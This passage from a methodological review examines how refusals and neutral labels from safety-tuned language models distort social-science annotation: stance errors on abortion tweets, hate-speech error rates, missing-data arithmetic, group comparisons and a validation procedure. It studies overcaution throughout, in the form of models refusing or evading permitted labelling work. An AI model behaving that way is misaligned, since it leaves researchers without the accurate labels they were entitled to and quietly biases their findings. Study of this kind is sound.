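All twelve estimates are too low, by between 13.6 percentage points (Mistral with the reasoning prompt) and 42.5 points (Zephyr with the safety prompt). Kotte's abstract gives a range of 24 to 40 points, but the abstract of the workshop version of *Two Wrongs, No Right* makes clear that this range covers only the plain prompt.

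Converting the percentages back into tweet counts gives a minimum number of errors for each model. The gold labels mark 189 tweets as AGAINST. With the plain prompt, Zephyr used that label 78 times, so it missed at least 111 of those tweets even if every use was correct. Mistral and Qwen each used it 123 times, so each missed at least 66.

Kotte reports that the models shifted from "against" towards "none", which he calls neutrality bias. But he doesn't report how many tweets each model labelled "none" or "favor", so the size of the shift is unknown. The separate counts matter because a model that labels an anti-abortion tweet "favor" has misread it rather than avoided taking a side. Mistral and Qwen found the same amount of opposition with the plain prompt, but their macro F1 scores were 0.650 and 0.554, so they can't have made the same mistakes.

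The safety prompt is a small test of whether caution pushes models towards neutrality. Compared with the plain prompt, it reduced the number of AGAINST labels by 19 for Mistral and 8 for Zephyr, but increased the number by 6 for Qwen. The depersonalised prompt, which doesn't mention safety, reduced Mistral's AGAINST labels by 16, so most of Mistral's change may reflect sensitivity to any new wording. A reminder to be safe also differs from safety tuning, and a model might respond to only one of them.

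### Too little hate speech, or too much

If safety tuning made models generally reluctant to pass harsh judgements, they should also find too little hate speech. Kotte measured this with two error rates. The false benign rate is the share of harmful texts that a model labels harmless, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it labels harmful. These are the results for the plain prompt:

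| Task and model | False benign rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech: Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech: Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language: Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language: Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language: Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Kotte calls a high false benign rate combined with a low false alarm rate "leniency bias", and the reverse "overcorrection". Zephyr was lenient on offensive language, missing almost three quarters of the offensive tweets and hardly ever raising a false alarm. Mistral and Qwen overcorrected on hate speech, flagging more than half of the harmless tweets.

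He presents leniency as typical of Zephyr and overcorrection as typical of Mistral and Qwen, but the table doesn't fully support this. On offensive language, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards leniency, missing a larger share of harmful tweets than the share of harmless tweets they wrongly flagged. On hate speech, Zephyr's two error rates were fairly close. The direction of the errors depended on the task as well as the model.

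Zephyr's estimate of the amount of hate speech was exactly right only because its errors happened to cancel out. Of the 500 tweets in the test, 215 (43.0%) were hateful. Zephyr missed 68 of these and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285, so it also labelled 215 tweets as hate speech, even though 136 of its labels were wrong. None of the other prompts produced the correct percentage, and their estimates ranged from 36.6% to 47.0%.

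Mistral missed 11 of the 215 hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 172 harmless ones, so its estimate of the number of hateful tweets was 376, or 75.2% of the total. Qwen's estimate was 70.6%.

Kotte interprets all three patterns as forms of social-desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks most acceptable. A model might avoid calling someone hateful because the label is unpleasant, or apply the label too freely to avoid seeming permissive. This explanation is hard to test because it fits both underuse and overuse of the label. It would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict which way a model will err before running it.

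### Refusals that may look neutral

Some outputs recorded as neutral could be refusals. Kotte's program converted each output to lower case, removed the punctuation and looked for a valid label. For outputs with reasoning it read the last line, and otherwise it could use the last label mentioned. The paper gives no rule for outputs without a label and no count of refusals.

Each of the twelve percentages estimated for abortion matches a whole number of tweets out of 280, so Kotte seems to have kept every tweet in the total. If refusals stayed in the total without a label, they lowered the share of AGAINST labels just as neutral labels would.

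The fallback rule could also have turned refusals into labels. An apology for being unable to "label hate speech", for example, would have counted as hate speech and might have added to the false alarms. This probably explains only a small part of the results, because most of the models Baumann and colleagues tested produced few unusable outputs on similar tasks. Kotte could show how often it happened by publishing the raw outputs.

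### Explanations other than safety tuning

Safety tuning can't explain much if the models had little of it. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) used a Llama, a Qwen and the same version of Mistral as Kotte. They note that of these three open models, only Llama had explicit safety training to refuse harmful content. Zephyr's developers aimed for helpfulness and did not address safety, yet Zephyr underestimated opposition to abortion the most.

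Kotte's results therefore can't simply be attributed to safety tuning. He doesn't claim that tuning caused them, since his three models also differ in their underlying model and training data. An effect of safety tuning is still possible. Zephyr learned partly from conversations written by ChatGPT and may have picked up some of its caution. An earlier Mistral model also refused most of the harmful stereotype prompts, whatever the source of that behaviour.

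Kotte's figures suggest that missed irony isn't the main cause of the stance errors, though it could explain some of them, because people often mock an opinion by pretending to share it. Zephyr was the best of the three models at recognising irony (macro F1 of 0.804) and the worst at stance on abortion, while Mistral was the worst at irony (0.624) and the best at stance. If missed irony were the main cause, the stance ranking should have been the reverse. However, three models are too few to settle the matter, and the irony task used different tweets.

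Small models may also lack the background knowledge to work out an implied stance. For example, the invented tweet "Every heartbeat deserves a birthday" doesn't mention abortion, so readers have to recognise the language of the anti-abortion movement. A model that misses the reference could reasonably answer "none".

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments and found that larger models, which should know more, were not consistently more reliable at classifying hate speech. The paper's sizes for commercial models are estimates, and Bangla is a harder test of language knowledge than English. The finding is therefore a reason not to assume that larger models label better, but it is not evidence about stance in English.

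Kotte's prompt asked for the author's stance "toward abortion as against, favor, or none" but did not define "none", so the label could cover unrelated and unclear tweets as well as balanced ones. Human coders who infer a stance from indirect hints will use "none" less often than a model that requires an explicit statement. The resulting gap would look like neutrality bias even if the model had no tendency to avoid controversy.

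More generally, a model may apply its own idea of a category instead of the researcher's. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) studied this with nine models and five datasets of toxic, hateful or offensive language, each with its own definition. Each model explained the concept in its own words, and models labelled more accurately when their explanation was similar to the dataset's definition.

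Casanova and colleagues found that better instructions corrected only 34.8% of the labels that models had first got wrong. The models rarely changed answers they were confident about, though a narrower definition did lead them to label fewer texts toxic. The study did not cover stance, but its results make it plausible that a model could keep a strict idea of what counts as taking a side, regardless of the codebook.

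The gold labels might also reflect the views of one group of people more than another. Brown, Atreja and colleagues looked for such differences in judgements of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness (*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, 2025). They collected 75,223 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using three prompts per dataset. They then compared these with the labels of individual annotators whose gender, education and, in most cases, race they knew.

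The models showed little tendency to side with any group. The estimated probability that a model agreed with a given group ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, and the favoured group changed between datasets. Models agreed more often with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but with non-white annotators in one of the two toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the annotators predicted the models' agreement far better than demographics did, and the choice of model and prompt also affected agreement.

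If differences on abortion are similarly small, the gender, race or education of Kotte's annotators can't explain errors of 24 to 40 percentage points. However, Brown and colleagues did not compare annotators by political party or religion, which probably matter more when people judge tweets about abortion. Their finding about disagreement is another reason to check whether the texts a model labels neutral are mainly those that human coders disagree about.

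### Stance labels from 2026 models

Kotte's models were small, and those that Rogers and Zhang used are several generations old. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 more recent language models on 18 annotation tasks in September 2026. Their stance task uses tweets from SemEval-2016, a research competition that is also the source of the stance tweets in TweetEval. They reused the prompts and test texts from a 2023 evaluation of GPT-4, which makes it possible to compare models three years apart:

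| Model | Macro F1 on stance (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 result) | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (lowest) | 56.1 |

None of the 19 models beat GPT-4's old score on stance. This is unusual, because the best new model beat GPT-4 on all but two of the 18 tasks. The top score for recognising types of figurative language, for example, rose from 17.5 to 92.5. Stance scores also didn't rise steadily with general ability, since Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 did better than its larger Opus 5.

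Stronger safety tuning could produce this pattern if it made newer models choose the neutral label more often. But newer models might also interpret "none" more strictly, or the gold labels might contain enough doubtful cases to limit any model's score. The prompts also differed slightly, because Ibrahim and Zaki added a line asking each model how confident it was. In a check of 16 of the models, this line changed stance accuracy by −6.7 to +1.8 percentage points. It raised Opus 5's accuracy by 1.8 points, so it doesn't explain why Opus 5 scored 10.5 points below GPT-4.

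Ibrahim and Zaki excluded invalid answers, so wrong labels, not refusals, must have lowered the stance scores. Across all the tasks, 312 of Claude Fable 5.1's 7,977 answers were invalid (3.9%), compared with 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ibrahim and Zaki don't report which labels the models confused, so their results can't show whether the models chose the neutral label too often. They could find out by counting how often each model labelled a FOR or AGAINST tweet "none".

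### Comparing a model before and after safety tuning

Comparing the same model before and after safety tuning would most directly test whether the tuning causes neutrality bias. No published study appears to have done this for stance labels, although several have made related comparisons.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares how often safety-tuned and untuned versions of several models refuse prompts from XSTest, a test suite for over-refusal. In English, Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 15% of prompts with safety tuning and 1% without it, while Llama 3.3 70B refused 7% with it and 8% without. Safety tuning can evidently affect models very differently, so a test of neutrality bias would need to include several.

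*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) addresses neutrality more directly. The study used 4,600 controversial posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. For each post, a model had to identify the politician's position, then answer that it supported that position, opposed it, was neutral or was not sure. The study compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions also trained to follow instructions. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

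This is good evidence that instruction training makes models more neutral when they give their own opinion, as developers generally intend. It doesn't show that the models misjudged the politicians' positions. Osman and colleagues asked for the model's opinion and the politician's position in the same prompt. If people labelled the stance of each post, researchers could use these data to check whether a model that declined to take a side still described the politician's position correctly.

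Spliethöver and colleagues compared models' labels before and after instruction training, but for stereotypes. The models had to decide whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise each of 728 short statements about social groups as a stereotype. With English prompts about the United States, the base models did better. Mistral's F1 score fell from 0.374 to 0.303 after instruction training, and Llama's fell from 0.406 to 0.272. (The paper names Llama for both pairs, but 0.303 is Mistral's score in its other results.) In Dutch and Chinese, the instruction-trained versions did better.

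Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that safety tuning, which is probably strongest in English, introduces a neutrality bias like the one Rogers and Zhang describe. Several of their results make this doubtful. Mistral had no explicit safety training, but its score fell too. The models mainly erred by accepting too many statements as recognised stereotypes, which is closer to overcorrection than to neutrality.

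They also read the responses in cases where a model was wrong with an English prompt but right with a Dutch one. Mistral's English responses were too generic, ignoring the culture in question, in 51 of 101 cases, compared with 8 of 90 for Llama. If safety tuning made responses generic, Llama should have given generic responses most often.

Gligorić and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 with and without training on human feedback doesn't help either, because the models had no neutral option.

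A convincing test would need two versions of a model, both able to follow a codebook. Researchers could make two copies of a model trained only to be helpful, then give one copy safety training and the other the same amount of ordinary training. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot isn't enough, because the chatbot has learned to follow instructions as well as to be cautious.

Both copies would then label the same posts with the same prompt. Several human coders should have independently agreed on each post's label without seeing any model's answers. The codebook should have separate labels for posts that are balanced, off-topic or too unclear to judge, and the researchers should count refusals separately.

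They should also include posts that take sides on something harmless, such as a brand of phone. Suppose the copy without safety training labels 10% of the side-taking posts on each subject neutral, while the safety-trained copy labels 30% neutral on abortion and 15% on phones. Neutral labels would have risen by 20 percentage points on abortion and 5 on phones. The 5-point rise suggests that safety training made the model more hesitant about stance in general, and the remaining 15 points on abortion suggest that it made the model avoid taking a side on a controversial subject.

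## How do refusals and neutral labels distort a study's results?

The damage that refusals and neutral labels do to a study's results depends less on their cause, which researchers often can't determine, than on which posts receive them. If a model skips posts at random, the study loses a little precision, but if it skips mainly posts that oppose vaccination, the study will underestimate opposition, however many posts it includes.

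### Which labels go missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Applied to labels, they look like this:

| Kind | When a label goes missing | Invented example | If the researcher drops the unlabelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | For reasons that have nothing to do with the post | The connection fails now and then | Smaller sample, no bias |
| Missing at random | More often for some posts, but only because of something the researcher has recorded for every post | The model refuses half of all posts with swear words, whatever their stance | Bias, which the researcher can remove |
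| Missing not at random | More often for some true categories, even among posts that are otherwise alike on record | The model refuses posts against vaccines more often than equally rude posts in favour | Bias, which the recorded data alone can't remove |

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps do follow a pattern. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts contain swear words, and 210 of those oppose vaccination. Of the other 700, 190 oppose it, so true opposition is 40%. If a model refuses half of the posts with swear words, regardless of stance, it labels 850 posts, of which 295, or 34.7%, oppose vaccination. But the labelled posts show the right rate of opposition within each set: 70% with swear words and 27% without. Weighting those rates by 300 and 700 brings the estimate back to 40%. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) describes the general remedy, which is to include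 the reason for the gaps as a variable in the analysis.

No such remedy is available when labels are missing not at random. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) defines this as the case where the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself. In annotation, this means a post's chance of getting a label depends on which label it should get.

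*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats safety refusals, slow connections and exceeded usage limits as sources of data missing completely at random. That seems right for connections and usage limits, but a safety-tuned model's refusals depend on the content of the text, so they are unlikely to be random. Missing outputs can still look random when the content is harmless. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* had models fill in questionnaires about how they learn, and the gaps in the Llama model's answers showed no pattern.

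A researcher can check whether refusals correlate with swearing, post length or date. But these checks can't rule out that refusals also depend on stance, because the refused posts have no stance labels.

### What remains after refusals

The size of the bias follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of *N* posts that oppose vaccination. The model refuses a share *r*₁ of the opposing posts and a share *r*₀ of the rest, and it labels everything else correctly. That leaves *pN*(1 − *r*₁) opposing posts with a label and (1 − *p*)*N*(1 − *r*₀) others. If the researcher drops the refusals, the estimate *p*′ is the opposing share of what remains, and *N* cancels out:

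*p*′ = *p*(1 − *r*₁) / [*p*(1 − *r*₁) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₀)]

When *r*₁ equals *r*₀, the refusal rates cancel too and *p*′ equals *p*. A model could refuse half of all posts and still give an unbiased estimate, provided it refused half of each category. Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the bias, where *r* is the overall refusal rate:

*p*′ − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₀ − *r*₁) / (1 − *r*)

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 posts, 400 oppose vaccination. The model refuses to label 30% of these (120 posts) and 5% of the other 600 (30 posts). It labels 280 opposing posts and 570 others, so the estimated share opposing vaccination is 280/850, or 32.9%, about 7 points below the true 40%.

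The usual margin of error doesn't capture this distortion. With 850 labelled posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 36% and doesn't include the true 40%. Collecting more posts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number, which is why *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that systematic error can mislead even in large samples.

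The bias can also go the other way. A model might refuse to label posts that quote anti-vaccine claims in order to rebut them. If it refused 5% of the opposing posts and 30% of the rest, the estimate would be 47.5%.

In practice the researcher doesn't know *r*₁ or *r*₀, only that 150 of 1,000 labels are missing. If none of the 150 unlabelled posts opposes vaccination, opposition is 280/1,000, or 28%. If all of them do, it is 430/1,000, or 43%. As long as the labels the model did give are correct, the true share for these posts must lie between these two figures.

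Some researchers choose one end of this range without presenting it as a choice. One study of content moderation counted every blocked post as a "yes", which would give 43% here. Another study recorded unreadable outputs as "not offensive", which corresponds to 28%.

The range is as wide as the share of missing labels, so it can be too wide to help when many are missing, as *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* points out. In the study of Twitter's ranking algorithm, GPT-4 left 11.7% of tweets without usable labels, so the upper and lower limits on any category's share of all the submitted tweets would be almost 12 percentage points apart. GPT-4o left fewer than 1% of texts unlabelled on most of the tasks that Baumann and colleagues tested, too few to move an estimated share by more than one percentage point.

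A low refusal rate can still greatly distort the estimate for a rare category. If 20 of 1,000 posts threaten doctors and the model refuses 10 of those and nothing else, the refusal rate is 1%, but the estimated share of threats falls from 2% to 1%. Safety tuning is most likely to cause refusals in categories like this one.

### Neutral labels leave no gap

If the model labels the 120 opposing posts NEITHER instead of refusing them, the estimate is 280/1,000, or 28%. This is the same as the lower limit in the refusal example, but no labels are missing, so the researcher has no reason to calculate an upper limit. More generally, if the model labels a share *e* of the opposing posts NEITHER, the estimate is *p*(1 − *e*).

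Wrongly labelling posts neutral distorts the results even when the model does it equally to both sides. Suppose a sample has 400 posts against vaccination, 400 in favour and 200 that are neither. If the model labels 30% of the posts on each side neutral, the counts become 280, 280 and 440, and the neutral share rises from 20% to 44%. If the model had instead refused 30% of the posts in each of the three categories, the shares among the remaining posts would have been correct.

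Kotte, whose three models all underestimated opposition in tweets about abortion, warns that neutrality bias can make public opinion look more moderate and less polarised than it is. The invented example fits that warning, but the balance between the two sides stays at 50:50. A study that reports only this balance would therefore be unaffected as long as the model evades both sides equally. If it evaded 30% of the opposing posts and 10% of the supportive ones, opponents would seem to make up 44% of those who take a side.

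### Comparing two groups

Many studies compare groups instead of estimating a single share. Suppose 60% of the posts in forum A and 20% of those in forum B oppose vaccination, and the model behaves the same way in both forums. In the refusal column, the model refuses 30% of opposing posts and 5% of the rest. In the evasion column, it labels 30% of opposing posts neutral.

| | True value | Refusals dropped | Evasion |
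|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition in forum A | 60% | 52.5% | 42% |
| Opposition in forum B | 20% | 15.6% | 14% |
| Difference | 40 points | 36.9 points | 28 points |
| A's share divided by B's | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Odds ratio | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

The refusals shrink the difference between the two shares and inflate their ratio, but they don't change the odds ratio. The odds are the number of opposing posts divided by the number of other posts, and the odds ratio is the odds in one forum divided by the odds in the other. Refusals multiply the odds in both forums by the same factor, 0.70/0.95, so the factor cancels.

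Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates odds ratios. A researcher who used it on the labelled posts would therefore get the right odds ratio, even though the difference in percentages would be wrong. This only works if the refusal rates are the same in both forums, and it doesn't work for evasion at all.

Refusals can also widen a difference in percentages. If true opposition were 95% and 75%, the same refusal rates would increase the gap from 20 points to about 24.

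If the model misses the same share *m* of opposing posts in both groups, and wrongly labels the same share *f* of other posts as opposing, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *m* − *f*. In the evasion example, *m* is 0.3 and *f* is 0, so a true difference of 40 points is measured as 28.

A model can get the overall share of hate speech right and still understate differences between groups. Zephyr's errors on hate speech cancelled out in Kotte's total, although it labelled 31.6% of hate speech as benign and 23.9% of benign content as hate speech. If those error rates applied to each of two groups, a true 20-point difference in their shares of hate speech would appear as 9 points.

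### When errors create or reverse a difference

Errors are a bigger problem when they're more common in one group than in the other. Suppose 45% of posts in forum A and 40% of those in forum B oppose vaccination. People in forum A swear a lot, and the model labels 30% of their opposing posts neutral, compared with 10% in forum B. The estimates are then 31.5% for forum A and 36% for forum B, so forum B appears more opposed. If true opposition were 40% in both, the estimates would still differ by 8 percentage points.

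Refusals can reverse a comparison between two groups. Suppose 45% of posts in forum A and 40% in forum B express opposition. If the model refuses 30% of the opposing posts and 5% of the rest in forum A, but 5% of all posts in forum B, the estimates based on the remaining posts are 37.6% for forum A and 40% for forum B, which wrongly makes forum B appear more opposed.

Gaps like these are realistic. GPT-4o, for example, left more tweets from Democrats in Congress unscored than tweets from Republicans, though the tweets themselves may have differed.

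The two groups could also be posts from two different years. If opposition rises from 40% to 45% while the researcher switches from a model that evades 10% of opposing posts to one that evades 30%, measured opposition will fall from 36% to 31.5%. Kotte warns that a researcher who changes models during a project could reverse the conclusion without changing the analysis.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that, to avoid these distortions in a linear regression where the label is the outcome, the model's errors must average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. In the first comparison of forums, evasion produced an average error of −18 points in forum A and −6 in forum B, so the gap between them shrank by the difference, 12 points. Had the average error been −10 points in both, the shares would have been wrong but the gap would have been right.

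Researchers also use labels to explain other outcomes, for example to test whether opposing vaccines makes people share a post more. Say 400 opposing posts get 50 shares on average and 600 other posts get 20. The model labels 120 of the opposing posts neutral, and these are the angriest and most popular ones, with 100 shares each. The 280 posts still labelled AGAINST average 29 shares, while the other 720, which now include the 120 popular ones, average 33. Researchers would conclude that opposing vaccines makes a post slightly less popular, although the opposing posts actually get more shares.

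If the model had refused those 120 posts and labelled the rest correctly, the averages would be 29 and 20. The difference would be in the right direction but less than a third of its true size. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* likewise concludes that systematic errors like these can weaken, exaggerate or reverse a relationship.

### A measured case: guessing race from names

The examples so far are invented, but Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured this kind of bias in real data in *Who Gets Counted?*. They asked language models to infer the race of 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records each voter's self-reported race, age and party registration. The researchers could therefore calculate the true answers to several questions and compare them with the answers from the models' labels.

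Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters in the four main racial groups. It openly refused to label about 21% of them, and it marked most of the other unlabelled voters "Unknown", an answer the prompt allowed. The unlabelled share was 75.0% for Black voters, 67.5% for White voters, 29.4% for Asian voters and 18.2% for Hispanic voters.

By Haiku's labels, 9.7% of the sample was Black, but the true figure was 25%. Missing labels account for much of the error. Among the 17,998 voters in the four main groups, 27.8% were Black, and Haiku left about 40% of the others unlabelled. With these rates, the formula above gives a Black share of 13.8%, even if every label Haiku assigned were correct.

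White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but the gap was 10.3 years when calculated from Haiku's labels. To find out why, Pipal and colleagues recalculated it using the voters' true race, but only for the voters Haiku had labelled, so any remaining error had to come from leaving out the unlabelled voters. Their omission accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 extra years.

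Nearly all of the selection bias came from the "Unknown" answers. The Black voters who got this answer averaged 55.0 years old, against 50.1 for all Black voters, so leaving them out made Black voters look younger. Haiku's open refusals were for younger Black voters. A researcher who counted only open refusals would have missed the main source of the bias.

The same labels understated the gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration. Among Black voters, 73.3% were registered Democrats, compared with 20.4% of White voters, a difference of 52.9 points. In Haiku's labels, the difference was 33.8 points. A researcher who knew only that Haiku left many Black voters unlabelled couldn't have predicted that its labels would exaggerate one difference and shrink the other.

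Missing labels also made Haiku look more accurate than it was. It was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, while pyethnicity, a conventional program trained on voter files, was right about 78.5% of all voters. But Haiku had skipped many of the difficult names, and on the voters that both labelled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate, at 90.0%. A validation that leaves out refused texts can inflate a stance classifier's measured accuracy in the same way.

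A model that answers more often doesn't necessarily produce more accurate comparisons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7% of voters in the four groups. It overstated the age gap by only 1.4 years, but it understated the difference in party registration by 27 points, a larger error than Haiku's.

This is good evidence that missing labels can seriously distort a result. It is weaker evidence that safety tuning causes the missing labels, because an "Unknown" may reflect real uncertainty about a name, and Pipal and colleagues say their data can't separate the two causes. Guessing a stranger's race is a more sensitive request than labelling the stance of a post, so stance studies will probably have fewer missing labels.

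### How often wrong labels change a conclusion

Baumann and colleagues tested how often a model's labels lead to a different statistical conclusion than human labels do. They used the 37 annotation tasks described earlier to form 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two sets of texts. One hypothesis is that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression with the human labels and others with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, 1.4 million regressions in all. They then checked whether the human and model labels both showed a difference that was statistically significant at the usual 5% level and in the same direction.

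| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.7% | 32.1% | 5.3% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Labels assigned at random | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The rate of false differences covers hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, while the rates of missed and reversed differences cover hypotheses where the human labels do show one. The overall risk weights these two groups equally, so it is half the sum of the other three columns.

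Even the best model led to a wrong conclusion almost a third of the time. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, only 2.7% of the estimates were within 10% of the size found with human labels.

The random labels hide almost every real difference between the groups but rarely produce a false one, because they are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences three times as often, so many of its errors were probably more common in one group than in the other, as in the example of the two forums.

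These rates cover all annotation errors and are very weak evidence about refusals, since the analysis excluded setups with more than 1% unusable outputs. GPT-4o left almost nothing unlabelled on two tasks, yet its labels led to wrong conclusions 23% of the time on stance towards climate change and 39% of the time on headlines about COVID-19, cancer and climate. Neutral labels could explain some of the errors on climate stance, but not those on headlines, because the headline task had only two categories, misinformation or not.

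Some of the wrong conclusions are also less serious than they sound, because changing only a few labels can move a result from just under the 5% significance threshold to just over it. Baumann and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimates from human and model labels differed significantly. Depending on the model, the estimates did differ significantly in 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions. The rest may have been borderline results.

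The 31% figure is also not the share of published findings that are wrong. About half of the hypotheses used information such as an author's party or gender, but the others compared texts with and without some keyword, short texts with long ones, or random halves of a dataset. Few researchers would write a paper about those comparisons.

A researcher who gets too many refusals will naturally try other prompts and models until the refusals stop, and each attempt is a new chance to get a different result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Choosing a model because it answers every time, without looking at the results first, isn't cheating, but it can still determine what the study finds.

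### What the label ends up measuring

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies measurement terms from the social sciences to computer systems. It distinguishes a construct, the idea a researcher wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces the numbers. For example, opposition to vaccination is a construct, and a codebook, a prompt and a model together make up one operationalisation of it.

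One of their examples resembles the problem of evasion. American hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that provide extra care, and many of these systems estimate a patient's need from the cost of their care. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs. Even accurate cost figures could therefore be a poor measure of need. In one system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

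An AGAINST label from a cautious model depends on both the post's content and which labels the model will give it. Refusals change which posts the study describes, so a finding about "posts on vaccination" applies only to the posts the model labelled. Evasion changes what the categories mean. AGAINST covers only the opposition that the model will label as opposition, and NEITHER combines balanced posts with posts whose stance the model avoided labelling.

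Jacobs and Wallach distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Repeating a request therefore tests only reliability. When Pipal and colleagues sent 200 names to Haiku again, it gave the same labels every time, so the age gap remained. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same ideas to models that judge other models' output, also treats systematic error as a problem of validity and random error as one of reliability.

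Results distorted by evasion can pass some tests of validity and fail others. The weakest test is face validity, which only requires results to look plausible. Distorted results can pass it because an estimate of 28% opposition looks as plausible as one of 40%.

Discriminant validity is more informative. A measure has it if it doesn't also measure some other construct. Suppose human coders find two sets of posts equally opposed to vaccination, one polite and one abusive. If a model labels the polite posts AGAINST and many of the abusive ones NEITHER, its labels partly measure politeness. A study that used these labels to test whether opponents of vaccination are angrier than supporters would underestimate the opponents' anger, because the model labelled many of the angriest posts NEITHER.

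Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Researchers often test for it by giving the same texts to a second model. Jacobs and Wallach caution that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security. Rogers and Zhang's four open models produced similar overall pictures of the Weibo posts, so a researcher who checked one against another would have been reassured, even though the experts disagreed with that picture.

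Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and it also depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the first comparison of forums, labels from a model that evaded 30% of opposing posts correctly showed that opposition was three times as common in forum A as in forum B. The same labels put opposition in forum A at only 42%, but they would be a bad basis for claiming that most people there accept vaccination.

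## How can researchers detect and correct the problem?

To find out whether refusals or neutral labels have distorted a study, a researcher needs the model's raw outputs and a random sample of texts that people have labelled. The outputs show which texts the model declined to label, and the human labels show which texts in the sample it wrongly called neutral.

### A procedure for finding refusals and evasion

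1. Save every output exactly as it arrived, including error codes and the results of repeated requests.
2. Sort the unusable outputs into refusals, blocked requests and formatting errors, and have a person read a sample of each.
3. Offer the model a CANNOT TELL label that is separate from NEITHER.
4. Once the prompt is final, draw a random sample from the whole collection, including the texts that the model refused. At least two people should label it without seeing the model's answers.
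5. Set the human labels against the outputs in a table, and report the errors for each category as well as the overall accuracy.
6. Compare the rates of refusals and neutral labels across topics, and across the groups that the study compares.

The order matters in step 4 because Törnberg rules out using the validation texts to improve the prompt. Doing so would make the model appear more accurate than it is.

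Here is what the table from step 5 might look like for an invented sample of 300 posts about vaccination:

| Human label | AGAINST | FOR | NEITHER | CANNOT TELL | Refusal | Blocked or badly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGAINST (120 posts) | 78 | 2 | 24 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| FOR (120 posts) | 1 | 105 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| NEITHER (60 posts) | 2 | 3 | 51 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The model labelled 234 of the 300 posts correctly, an accuracy of 78%. Leaving out the 25 outputs without a stance label would raise accuracy to 85% without improving the model. The results for each stance are more informative. The model correctly labelled 88% of the posts in favour of vaccination but only 65% of those against. It labelled 20% of the opposing posts neutral, compared with 8% of the supportive ones, and 11 of its 12 refusals were of opposing posts. A study based on these labels would underestimate opposition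 to vaccination.

A study that compares two forums needs a table like this for each, since a combined table can't show whether the model evades more often on posts from one of them. Comparing topics helps to find the cause. If the model refuses posts about bus timetables as often as political ones, controversy isn't the reason.

### "Cannot tell" and "neutral"

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a codebook has no separate label for unclear texts. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments, with instructions to choose "Neutral" if the sentiment was unclear and "No" if they didn't know whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. They labelled 1.85% of comments hateful, compared with 9.2% in the human reference. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper also describes human calibration of its labels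 as future work. But a codebook that sends doubtful cases to "No" will produce too many "No" labels even if the model has no safety tuning.

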